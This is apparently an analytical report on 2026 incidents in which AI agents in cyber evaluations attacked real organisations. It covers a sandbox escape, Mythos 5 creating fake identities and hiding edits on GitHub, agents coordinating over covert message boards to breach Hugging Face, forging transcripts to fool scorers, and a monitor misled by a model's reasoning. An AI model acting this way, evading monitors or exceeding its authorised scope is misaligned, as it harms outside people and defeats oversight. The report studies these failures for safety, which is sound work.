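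OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember helped the new model behave well for longer. If forgetting were the whole cause, many of these failures would be lapses. A critic on the blog thezvi doubts that the model forgot it was not supposed to escape its sandbox, and argues that its goals were overriding its instructions. The scanner case supports the critic, since a model that explains how it is getting past a restriction has not forgotten the restriction. Forgetting better explains the GitHub post, where the model may have lost track of which of two conflicting instructions came first, but it does not explain the hour the model spent searching for a way out of the sandbox.

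Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. It timed out before it took effect, so its low severity was partly luck. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, but it did not publish how often such behaviour had occurred before or after, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

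### Did the agents think the world was simulated?

Anthropic first explained its own incidents by saying that the models attacked real systems because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that those systems were part of a simulation. If so, the failures were mistakes, and the fault lay mainly with whoever left the internet connected. A LessWrong post, *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, objected at the time that researchers could not establish what a model believed just by reading its reasoning. In September Anthropic agreed that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model said.

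There is evidence for the simulation explanation. Mythos 5's prompt contained a false statement, and a true statement in the results of its actions was enough to stop the original plan in every replay. Anthropic found no sign that the model tried to hide evidence, coordinate with other instances or pursue anything beyond the exercise. In simulated versions of the exercise that the researchers built later, every run where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful also included it writing that the situation was fake in some way. In about a quarter of these runs, though, it accepted that the infrastructure was real and thought only the people were bots. These versions were in fact simulated, so they cannot establish what it would do if it accepted that everything was real.

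The false prompt can't fully explain the model's behavior, though. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. In the package run, the way the model formed and kept its belief was also suspicious. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real, although the answer determined whether its plan would attack strangers. It spent hundreds of actions on tasks that are rarely part of an exercise, such as looking for money. Its doubts were strongest just after it chose the plan and faded as the plan advanced, even though the evidence suggested that the internet was real.

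Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is already doing. The research model showed a milder form. While it was testing the internet, it treated 31% of the evidence as real in its reasoning, while a separate instance classed 66% of the same evidence as real. But when the researchers raised this with it afterwards, it admitted at least some bias every time.

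It is harder to establish whether Mythos 5 knew the environment was real despite its stated reasoning. The researchers used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words to examine 234 actions where its reasoning referred to the environment as simulated. In 44 of them, the tools produced a description of a real environment. But these tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

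The model most likely made a mistake that its task helped to produce. Ordinary, sincere false beliefs tend to weaken as contrary evidence accumulates, but this one grew stronger and always supported continuing the task. In the "misventions" that Reason described, a mistaken belief leads to rule-breaking. Here, the plan also seems to have shaped the belief. The expected harm from such a mistake is much like that from a violation until someone corrects it too clearly to be reinterpreted, and such clear correction is rare because few real environments are labelled as real.

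The reply would also be incomplete if the belief were entirely sincere. When the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%, it was proposing to accept that risk of attacking strangers in order to finish an exercise. If the attack would do 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 50 units, and the flag was hardly worth that. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's published principles for Claude advise a model that suspects a test that it is "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". This advice is becoming more relevant. In 43% of audit transcripts for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's tools found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. The figure does not show whether the choice was better or worse as a result.

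Biased reasoning can also mislead the monitors meant to catch it. One of Anthropic's monitors uses a Claude model to review completed transcripts for sabotage and recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of the actions in the package run because it accepted Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning that nothing real was at stake, instead of judging the evidence independently. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

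## The same violation in many runs: Claude Opus 4.7 and the UK institute's tests

A single run can show an agent persisting, as in the malicious package case, but not whether other copies of the model would have done the same. To find that out, several copies have to face the same situation, as happened in two sets of security tests. In one, four copies of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company. In the other, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, found that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

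### Four attacks on the same company

Anthropic analysed the Opus 4.7 attacks alongside the package run. The model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise in which the flag was the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application, so it had to break into the application. As in the package run, the internet connection was open by mistake and the model had no list of permitted targets.

In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 of its 2,074 actions attacking the correct target and never found the flag. It then looked for anything else belonging to the fictional company and found a real company with an almost identical name, whose web application was on the public internet. Over the next 150 actions it downloaded every user's email address, read other user data, deleted an account and copied people's chat histories. It stopped when the company's server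 no longer responded. The other three runs were similar, though this one included the most aggressive actions.

The attacks required both the open connection, which let the model reach the company, and the similar name, which was its only reason to think the company was its target. Any copy that gave up on the intended target and searched for the fictional company's other systems was likely to find the same website.

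Earlier attacks may also have contributed to some later ones. In the company's system, the model found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com" (CTF is short for capture the flag), and Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them. A copy that found such an account could easily take it as a sign that the website belonged to the exercise. Near the end of the run, the model wondered whether the exercise's creator had added one of the users to serve as the flag.

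### Answers about permission

Anthropic's researchers paused the transcript at several points during the attack and questioned the model. It answered yes 89% of the time when asked whether the company was real, and 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorisation. The rest of its answers were unsure. The researchers also asked it how likely three explanations were. Its average estimates were 47% for a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% for a system built for the exercise, and 25% for a real company with no connection to the exercise.

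Opus 4.7 thus estimated that it had a one in four chance of attacking strangers, five times the chance Mythos 5 once gave. But it rarely considered this risk unprompted. When the researchers replayed key moments, its reasoning included questions about who owned the system or had given permission only 1.5% of the time.

When the researchers followed up by asking who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. In one exchange, the model was initially 95% sure that it had permission. After one more question, it listed things it should not have done, including deleting the account, and gave up on the flag.

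The researchers then restarted the run with various cues added.

| Added cue | Only read pages or data | Changed data, tried to bypass a login, or scanned the system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| **A domain record showing that the business was years old** | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| **A notice on the company's system forbidding access** | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| **An explicit instruction not to access the system** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

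The domain record made almost no difference, probably because the model already treated the company as real. The notice cut the more serious actions to about a tenth. Some of the reading that continued was harmless, such as browsing public pages.

The percentages are consistent with about 48 replays for each cue. If so, the true rate for the bottom row could be as high as about 6% despite the observed zero, so the instruction may not always work.

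### A violation or a shared mistake?

The attacks rested on a false belief about permission, which makes them look like mistakes. But the model could also recognise that they crossed a limit, because it admitted this whenever someone asked who had authorised them. They are therefore close to Reason's misventions.

The model's response to a barrier suggests that the mistake mattered more. Like a refusal that gives its reason, the notice forbidding access removed the model's false belief, and the model then mostly left the company alone. OpenAI's paused model, by contrast, worked around a scanner that had just blocked it. Still, the mistake was convenient, because Opus 4.7 had failed for 1,800 actions and a new target offered another chance at the flag. The model never checked whether it was allowed to attack that target.

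The four runs are good evidence that a failure can recur across instances, but weak evidence that violations recur more than other failures. Copies that all misread a date format would repeat that error too. Opus 4.7 seldom asks about permission, and its copies all ran in an environment where not asking led to an attack.

The four attacks also did not necessarily do four times the harm of one. Downloading the same email addresses a second time adds little harm, but each deletion can destroy something new. If the four copies had attacked four different companies, they would probably have done much more damage.

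### Correcting every copy

The case also supports the argument that systematic failures are easier to fix, because one sentence stopped Opus 4.7 in every replay. But somebody has to notice the failure first, and Anthropic identified the attacks only when it searched old transcripts in July 2026, after all four runs had ended.

Because of the momentum effect, the same sentence might also have influenced the model much less at the start of the exercise.

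An instruction written for Opus 4.7 would also have left the same trap in place for other models. Anthropic took the transcript up to the moment when Opus 4.7 found the company and had nine models, including Opus 4.7, take the next turn. Opus 4.7 held back in about 17% of replays, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in just under half, and Mythos 5.1 in about 82%. One weakness of the test is that the other eight models were continuing another model's actions, but all nine went ahead at least some of the time. Closing the internet connection would have protected the company from all of them.

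### AISI's 122 runs

In July 2026 AISI tested seven models while comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for security exercises. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving one of the test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team stopped all the runs within an hour. The unauthorized activity had begun three days earlier.

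In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing website. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve its change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

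The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it considered that several cases came close to causing harm because avoiding it depended on people being careful.

The attempt is strong evidence that violations persist. Unlike in the package run, a person had objected to the action itself, and the model responded by hiding what it had done. In its assessment of the AISI incident, Anthropic called the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026).

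AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two in a single run. The tests included 43 runs of Mythos 5, 35 of GPT-5.6 Sol and 44 of the other five models combined.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5** | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 35 | 1 | 3% | 1–15% |
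| **Five other models** | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals and assume that the runs were independent. On the same assumption, if all seven models were equally prone to such actions, there would be only about a 1 in 3,000 chance that Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten runs, so the model clearly mattered. The result for the other five models is only limited reassurance, because each had only about nine runs on average. A model that acted this way a fifth of the time would still have a 13% chance of showing no such actions in nine runs.

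Copies of Mythos 5 behaved differently despite sharing the same weights, and 34 of the 43 runs had no unsanctioned actions. The violations served a goal but varied from run to run, so they do not match the simplest form of the argument, in which every copy in the same situation crosses the same limit. Even so, at 21% per run, ten runs of the exercise would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one violation.

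### Counting clustered events

AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours, most of which came from one sustained line of activity by Mythos 5, so they are not 19 independent events. That activity probably extended over more than one run. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions across nine runs, with at least one in each, so no single run can have included more than nine.

The runs could affect each other because the agents left things on the public internet. One agent posted messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used these. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* guesses that GPT-5.6 Sol was one of them. If so, its single run with unsanctioned actions is poor evidence of what the model would do without help. Agents shared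 methods on a larger scale in an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

This recurrence differs from the one in the argument, where copies with the same weights may separately commit the same violation. An agent that leaves a working account on GitHub makes the violation easier for every agent that finds it, including agents built on other models.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for results that come in clusters. If n results fall into groups of m, and two results from the same group have a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho), they provide about as much information as a smaller number of independent results:

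> effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose researchers ask a model the same question 100 times at one point in a transcript, and its answers have a correlation of 0.5. The formula gives 100 ÷ 50.5, so the 100 answers provide about as much information as two independent ones. Anthropic likewise says that repeating its questions to Mythos 5 at the same actions would have added very little precision.

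Nobody has measured the correlation between AISI's runs. If the 43 runs of Mythos 5 fell into groups of ten that could find what the others in their group had left behind, and the correlation within each group was 0.3, they would give about as much information as 12 independent runs. The rate would still be 21%, but its plausible range would widen from 11–35% to about 7–50%.

Adding up the damage requires counting every action, because each may harm somebody. But estimating how often a model misbehaves in a certain situation means counting runs, including those in which it did nothing wrong. To calculate a rate from the four attacks by Opus 4.7, we would also need to know how many copies faced the same choice and did not attack the company.

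An estimate of how often such situations arise should count the four runs once, because they had the same cause. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. It found six runs in which Claude attacked outside systems, or one in 23,500, but only three incidents, or one in 47,000. The search missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August.

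### AISI's share in the causes

AISI attributes the violations partly to its own choices. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It did not tell the agents to leave outside people alone, because it did not think models with alignment training needed that instruction. It also had no real-time monitoring of the runs.

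In a number of runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. These agents were in a similar position to the British Rail shunters, whose rules left no permitted way to do the job. But the error cannot be the whole explanation, since some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

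AISI chose the open connection and the missing filters for the whole exercise, so they don't explain why Mythos 5 behaved so much worse than the others. The faulty prompts could explain part of the difference if they fell mostly in Mythos 5's runs.

AISI has since added controls on internet access, monitoring during runs, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. These changes apply to every model, so nobody has to predict which one will misbehave. In an October post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models in it behave as expected.

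### What the replays found

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 acted as it did. In AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code. They gave it a summary of its work so far, like the one compaction produces. The original summary had called the real people "personas", so the researchers replaced such words with neutral ones. The model then continued for up to 50 turns while another AI model simulated the results of its actions.

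The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, including that the internet was live, that the maintainer was out of scope, and that the attack would affect real people. Another was that nothing in the exercise used the project's releases, so the attack would not lead to the flag. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued attacking in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

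In Anthropic's replays of the package run, by contrast, one plain statement that a host was real made the model drop its original plan every time. The momentum effect may explain the difference. In the package run, the model was only about to commit to its plan, but in AISI's run it had already opened an account and posted a malicious message to the project. The placement of the clarifications in AISI's run may matter too, since they were scattered through a long summary instead of appearing in the latest result.

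The clarification about the flag complicates the claim that violations are purposeful, because it should have left the attack without a purpose. But as the attack went on, Mythos 5 more often said, when questioned, that attacking the maintainer would help it solve the task. It also more often said that the maintainer was simulated. In 18 of the 25 replays, another AI model judged that the new evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged that the evidence favoured a link in only one.

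The researchers also questioned the model separately, without letting it continue. After about four clarifications, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It could therefore recognise the limit, which makes the attack a violation even if it reasoned mistakenly while working. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they had no access to details of the training and could not test this.

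Copies of Mythos 5 also gave the same bad reasons. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, the model cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project in about 90% of its answers. It took the file as a sign that the exercise's designers had planted the project, though many human programmers keep such a file. In about a third of its answers, it argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of it. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these arguments, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them.

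Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Of the seven in the main comparison, six often continued the attack in situations where, when questioned, they said it would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The gap between answers and actions depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. All the models were continuing an attack that Mythos 5 had begun.

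### A hundred simulated exercises

To see whether the incident was a one-off, the researchers built 100 simulated security exercises, each beginning with a summary of earlier failed attempts. They ran each exercise several times per model and counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
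| **Mythos 5** | 500 | 60% |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 300 | 32% |
| **Opus 4.8** | 200 | 8% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 500 | 7% |
| **Opus 5** | 500 | 1% |
| **Mythos 5.1** | 300 | 0.3% |
| **Opus 5.5** | 300 | 0% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 500 | 0% |

The violation therefore recurs across many situations as well as across copies. The researchers chose situations likely to provoke it, so the rates don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary work. Runs of the same exercise are probably also correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the 500 runs of Mythos 5 provide about as much information as 167 independent runs.

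A model can have a low rate without respecting the limit. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 held back, their main reason was usually a practical barrier, such as being unable to open an account. The other five mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's rate of zero could rise if the barriers were lower. Opus 4.8's 8% may also be too low, because it ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

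The simulation could distort the rates in either direction. A model that recognises the simulation may attack more freely because it believes nobody will get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its 32% rate may overstate what it would do to a real project. A model that suspects a test of its alignment may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Claude models raised it much more often.

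This is why the two follow-ups disagree about the newer models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents the dispute as a choice between two explanations, better training and greater awareness of being evaluated. In September, Anthropic had attributed a decline in biased reasoning to changes in training. Järviniemi and colleagues do not rule this out, but they cannot separate the effect of training from that of the rise in awareness.

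The measured improvement also depends heavily on the test. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, which had no permitted solution, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 1% or less in AISI's tests. Mythos 5 had the highest rate in both, at about 80% in Anthropic's and 60% in AISI's.

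## The Hugging Face intrusion: violations shared between agents

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given each agent its own sandbox and task, with no approved way to contact the others. The agents found a way to leave each other notes anyway, so each could use what any other had discovered. A few agents in AISI's tests had also reused what earlier ones left behind, but in this attack hundreds worked together for days.

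The fullest accounts are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Because this was far too much to read, AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the analysis. METR expects that the agents made some errors nobody caught.

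### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 security tasks. Each task requires an agent to retrieve a flag by exploiting one particular weakness in a program. Under the instructions, an agent using any other method would fail. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

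The sandboxes had no direct internet access. Agents could download software only through Artifactory, a program that stored copies of software packages on OpenAI's own network. On 8 July, agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. Early the next morning, an agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose secrets, including more credentials. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on the servers.

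Over the next two days, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system, and copied some private data into a public dataset.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. It had logged more than 17,000 of their actions, rebuilt the compromised machines and reported the attack to law enforcement.

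### Early signals

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| **12–26 May** | Left notes in Artifactory asking for missing files, and later reached the internet through it | An internal team noticed some of this around 26 May |
| **26–27 June** | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | Traced an alert to ExploitGym agents and let the run continue |
| **4–6 July** | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Took it offline and rebuilt it with the known flaws blocked |
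| **7–8 July** | Reached the internet through another flaw and started a new message board | Restarted the tests, but did not notice the breach |
| **11–13 July** | Attacked Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| **19 July** | Took over parts of OpenAI's own research systems | Received an alert and stopped the evaluation |

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, two days after the first breach. OpenAI took much longer to realise what had happened. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. That was nine days after the first breach and 12 days after the agents had got back onto the internet.

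OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response. The clearest came on 27 June, when responders already knew agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to get around the network controls, but the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the run. After the outage in July, OpenAI treated the problem mainly as a set of flaws in Artifactory, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the importance of the notes.

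New runs found another way out within about a day of the restart, so blocking one method did not end the violation. The agents that found the next method were not the ones OpenAI had stopped. The violation therefore persisted across runs of the model, rather than within a single run as in the earlier cases.

### How notes linked the runs

The attack spread from a few agents to hundreds in five steps.

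1. Many agents were stuck. In OpenAI's testing, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. Stuck agents looked for other ways to get the flag, and Artifactory was one of the few systems they could all reach.
2. One agent left a note. On 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible realised that it could create folders in Artifactory and that other agents could see them. It put a request for ideas in a folder's name. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting.
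3. The notes outlasted the runs. The first agent passed its findings to a newer one that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent then gave hundreds of assignments to others.
4. Each discovery made the next violation easier. After the malicious dataset worked, another agent reproduced the method and posted it. The share of agents on the message board that had joined the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% that day.
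5. The growing number of participants gave other agents a reason to join. One recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The four copies of Opus 4.7 that attacked the same company had all made the same mistake, so stopping one probably would not have stopped the others. In the Hugging Face case, stopping the agent that posted the method might have kept hundreds of others out, at least until another agent found the method.

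The 90% figure covers only agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack. Most of them had got there by looking for ways to cheat. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI started never joined the board.

Some agents also came up with the same ideas independently. Other agents had started a separate message board about five hours earlier, and two agents each seem to have invented personal mailboxes on their own. Copies of one model can have the same idea separately, and other copies can then learn it from notes.

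### What sharing does to expected harm

Correlation alone left the expected number of failures unchanged in the earlier calculation, but shared notes raise each agent's chance of committing the violation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intrusion requires three discoveries and that each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. A single agent has a one in a million chance of making all three. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.07%. If they share every discovery, they need only one agent to make each, and their chance of success is:

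> (1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰)³ ≈ 99.7%

The example assumes that the agents' chances are independent. If one of the discoveries were beyond every agent, sharing would not help. The example may also exaggerate how much the agents needed each other, because OpenAI attributes the main chain of the Hugging Face intrusion to a single instance of the research model. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that no agent could have reached alone, but says it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped overall.

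Sharing mainly helped the agents get further and faster. They went from running code on one worker to administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours. The harm did not grow in proportion to the number of agents, because once one agent had posted a password, another agent reading it did little extra damage.

Notes also weaken a remedy that worked well in the invented example, stopping a run after its first blocked violation. Stopping a run normally discards what the agent has learned, but a note preserves it for the next agent. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, and METR does not know why. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents downloaded Hugging Face's private code the next day. On 19 July, agents built on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier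 agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator rights.

### A check that did not exist

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to get test solutions. METR found a more complicated motive when it had analysis agents examine 100 transcripts from the hour when most agents joined the attack. In 97, the agent showed interest in how ExploitGym's scoring program worked, and in 89 it showed interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts. Interest in the scoring program was the main motive about twice as often as interest in solutions or transcripts.

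Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any task. They did not submit them because they had read the benchmark's research paper and believed that a checker would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool this checker, but OpenAI was not using one, and the flags would have received full marks.

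The attack was still a violation rather than a mistake, because this false belief was about what the agents would gain, not what they were allowed to do. By contrast, Mythos 5 had written that its targets were simulated, and Opus 4.7 had assumed that it had permission. METR found no case of an agent concluding that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This is one of the clearest examples of a violation among the incidents so far.

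Knowing the limit rarely changed what the agents did. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the stolen credentials. A third asked on the board whether it could email a dataset's owner from a hacked account, and dropped the idea when another agent objected. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

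Some agents also gave up their own chance of success to help the group, running experiments that could crash their own run or destroy their own target so that others could learn from the result. One agent agreed to such a test after being asked whether it would accept "permadeath". This complicates the idea that a violation serves the agent's own task. An agent working only for itself has no reason to continue once its task is hopeless, but these agents could still see a benefit to others in continuing.

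### Training as a common cause

OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that it had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied it, and received a reward. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and serious unauthorised sharing between agents rose sharply. OpenAI thinks agents got the idea of improvised message boards from training with an approved tool for working together.

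Before any of the 700 agents read a note, their shared training had already made them more likely to look for forbidden routes and to treat messages from other agents as useful. They then got the method from the message board.

Anthropic tested part of this explanation with a simplified simulation of the attack. The model receives a capture-the-flag task that it cannot complete honestly and is told that exploiting an unrelated weakness does not count. To get the flag, it has to take over a simulated package store, upload a malicious dataset to a simulated Hugging Face, and use a stolen credential to read private data. It can also find other agents' notes explaining the attack. Anthropic made each step easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill.

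None of eight production Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.8, ever attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that rewarded exploiting flawed scoring did so in 38% of runs (plausible range 26–52%). The extra training is the most likely reason for the difference. That fits OpenAI's account of its own model and supports the view that flawed rewards can make every copy of a model prone to the same violation.

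The simulation is weaker evidence that the production models are safe. The range for the variant is consistent with about 50 runs. If Anthropic ran each of the other models equally often, a model that never attacked could still have a true rate of up to about 7%. Rates also vary greatly between simulations. Mythos 5 never attacked in this one, but it had the highest rate of harmful actions in Anthropic's other capture-the-flag scenario.

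The notes in the simulation could not reproduce the pressure from hundreds of active agents handing out assignments and urging others to join. As in AISI's simulated exercises, a model that realises it is in a simulation may also behave better or worse than it otherwise would. Anthropic did not test the OpenAI models involved, and METR could not query the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. It is therefore uncertain how much of the attack came from training and how much from the situation.

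### Conditions that made the attack more likely

Like Anthropic and AISI in their tests, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and the evaluation asked the models to attack software. After the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym again with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers use. In these preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI also found that the automatic reviewer it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked.

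These are good reasons not to apply the July rates to ordinary use, but they do not remove the danger of sharing. If a hundredfold drop applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would remain, and one of them could still post a method for others. A request to hack one program also does not explain an attack on an outside company, since the instructions named the weakness to use.

The agents' goal was also narrow. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on a testing goal, and neither investigation reported an attempt to damage Hugging Face for its own sake. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. The narrow goal probably limited what the agents did with their access, but it did not limit how much access they sought, because almost any private system might have contained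 something useful about the benchmark.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that arose from an unusual combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents. But that combination had already occurred during training in May, when an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note asking other agents for it. OpenAI also says that impossible tasks are hard to avoid, because the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task has a permitted solution.

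### OpenAI's response

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. Five days later, it stopped all training and use of the research model. It now requires high-risk workloads to run in stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network isolation. The separation matters because Artifactory was the approved source of software, and the agents also used it to exchange messages and to get out. Its flaws therefore caused several protections to fail together, which is known as a common-cause failure.

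OpenAI has also expanded its use of monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions. The monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of a serious warning, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The estimate is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, and METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to hide from people.

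The agents' recorded actions were less reliable evidence, because the agents shared a technique for making a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. They hoped to fool the automated scorer. METR found altered records in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small tests. A monitor that read only the recorded commands could have missed anything the agents did this way.

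## Violation rates and severity across model generations

In the hypothetical comparison of two agents, the newer one committed half as many violations as the older one, but each did ten times as much damage. Real models could do better or worse than this. Expected harm will fall if developers train violations out of their models faster than the models gain reach. Several measurements from 2026 cover the frequency or severity of violations, but rarely both. The clearest figures on frequency come from Anthropic, which tested eight Claude models in the same simulated situations.

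### Eight models in the same two tests

In these tests another AI model, called the auditor, sets the tested model a task, makes up the result of each command and answers as anyone the model contacts. One scenario, which Anthropic based on the summer's incidents, is a capture-the-flag exercise in which the model can reach the flag only by going outside the stated scope. The researchers ran it 150 times per model and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

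The other scenario covers ordinary coding work, including software engineering, data engineering and running servers. The model cannot finish its task without probing or breaking the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Here the researchers counted the runs in which the model made a concrete attempt to cross that boundary.

| | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
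| **Opus 4.6** | 21% | 56% |
| **Sonnet 4.6** | 27% | 70% |
| **Opus 4.7** | 22% | 48% |
| **Opus 4.8** | 39% | 35% |
| **Mythos 5** | 82% | 59% |
| **Sonnet 5** | 12% | 26% |
| **Opus 5** | 31% | 15% |
| **Mythos 5.1** | 33% | 0% |

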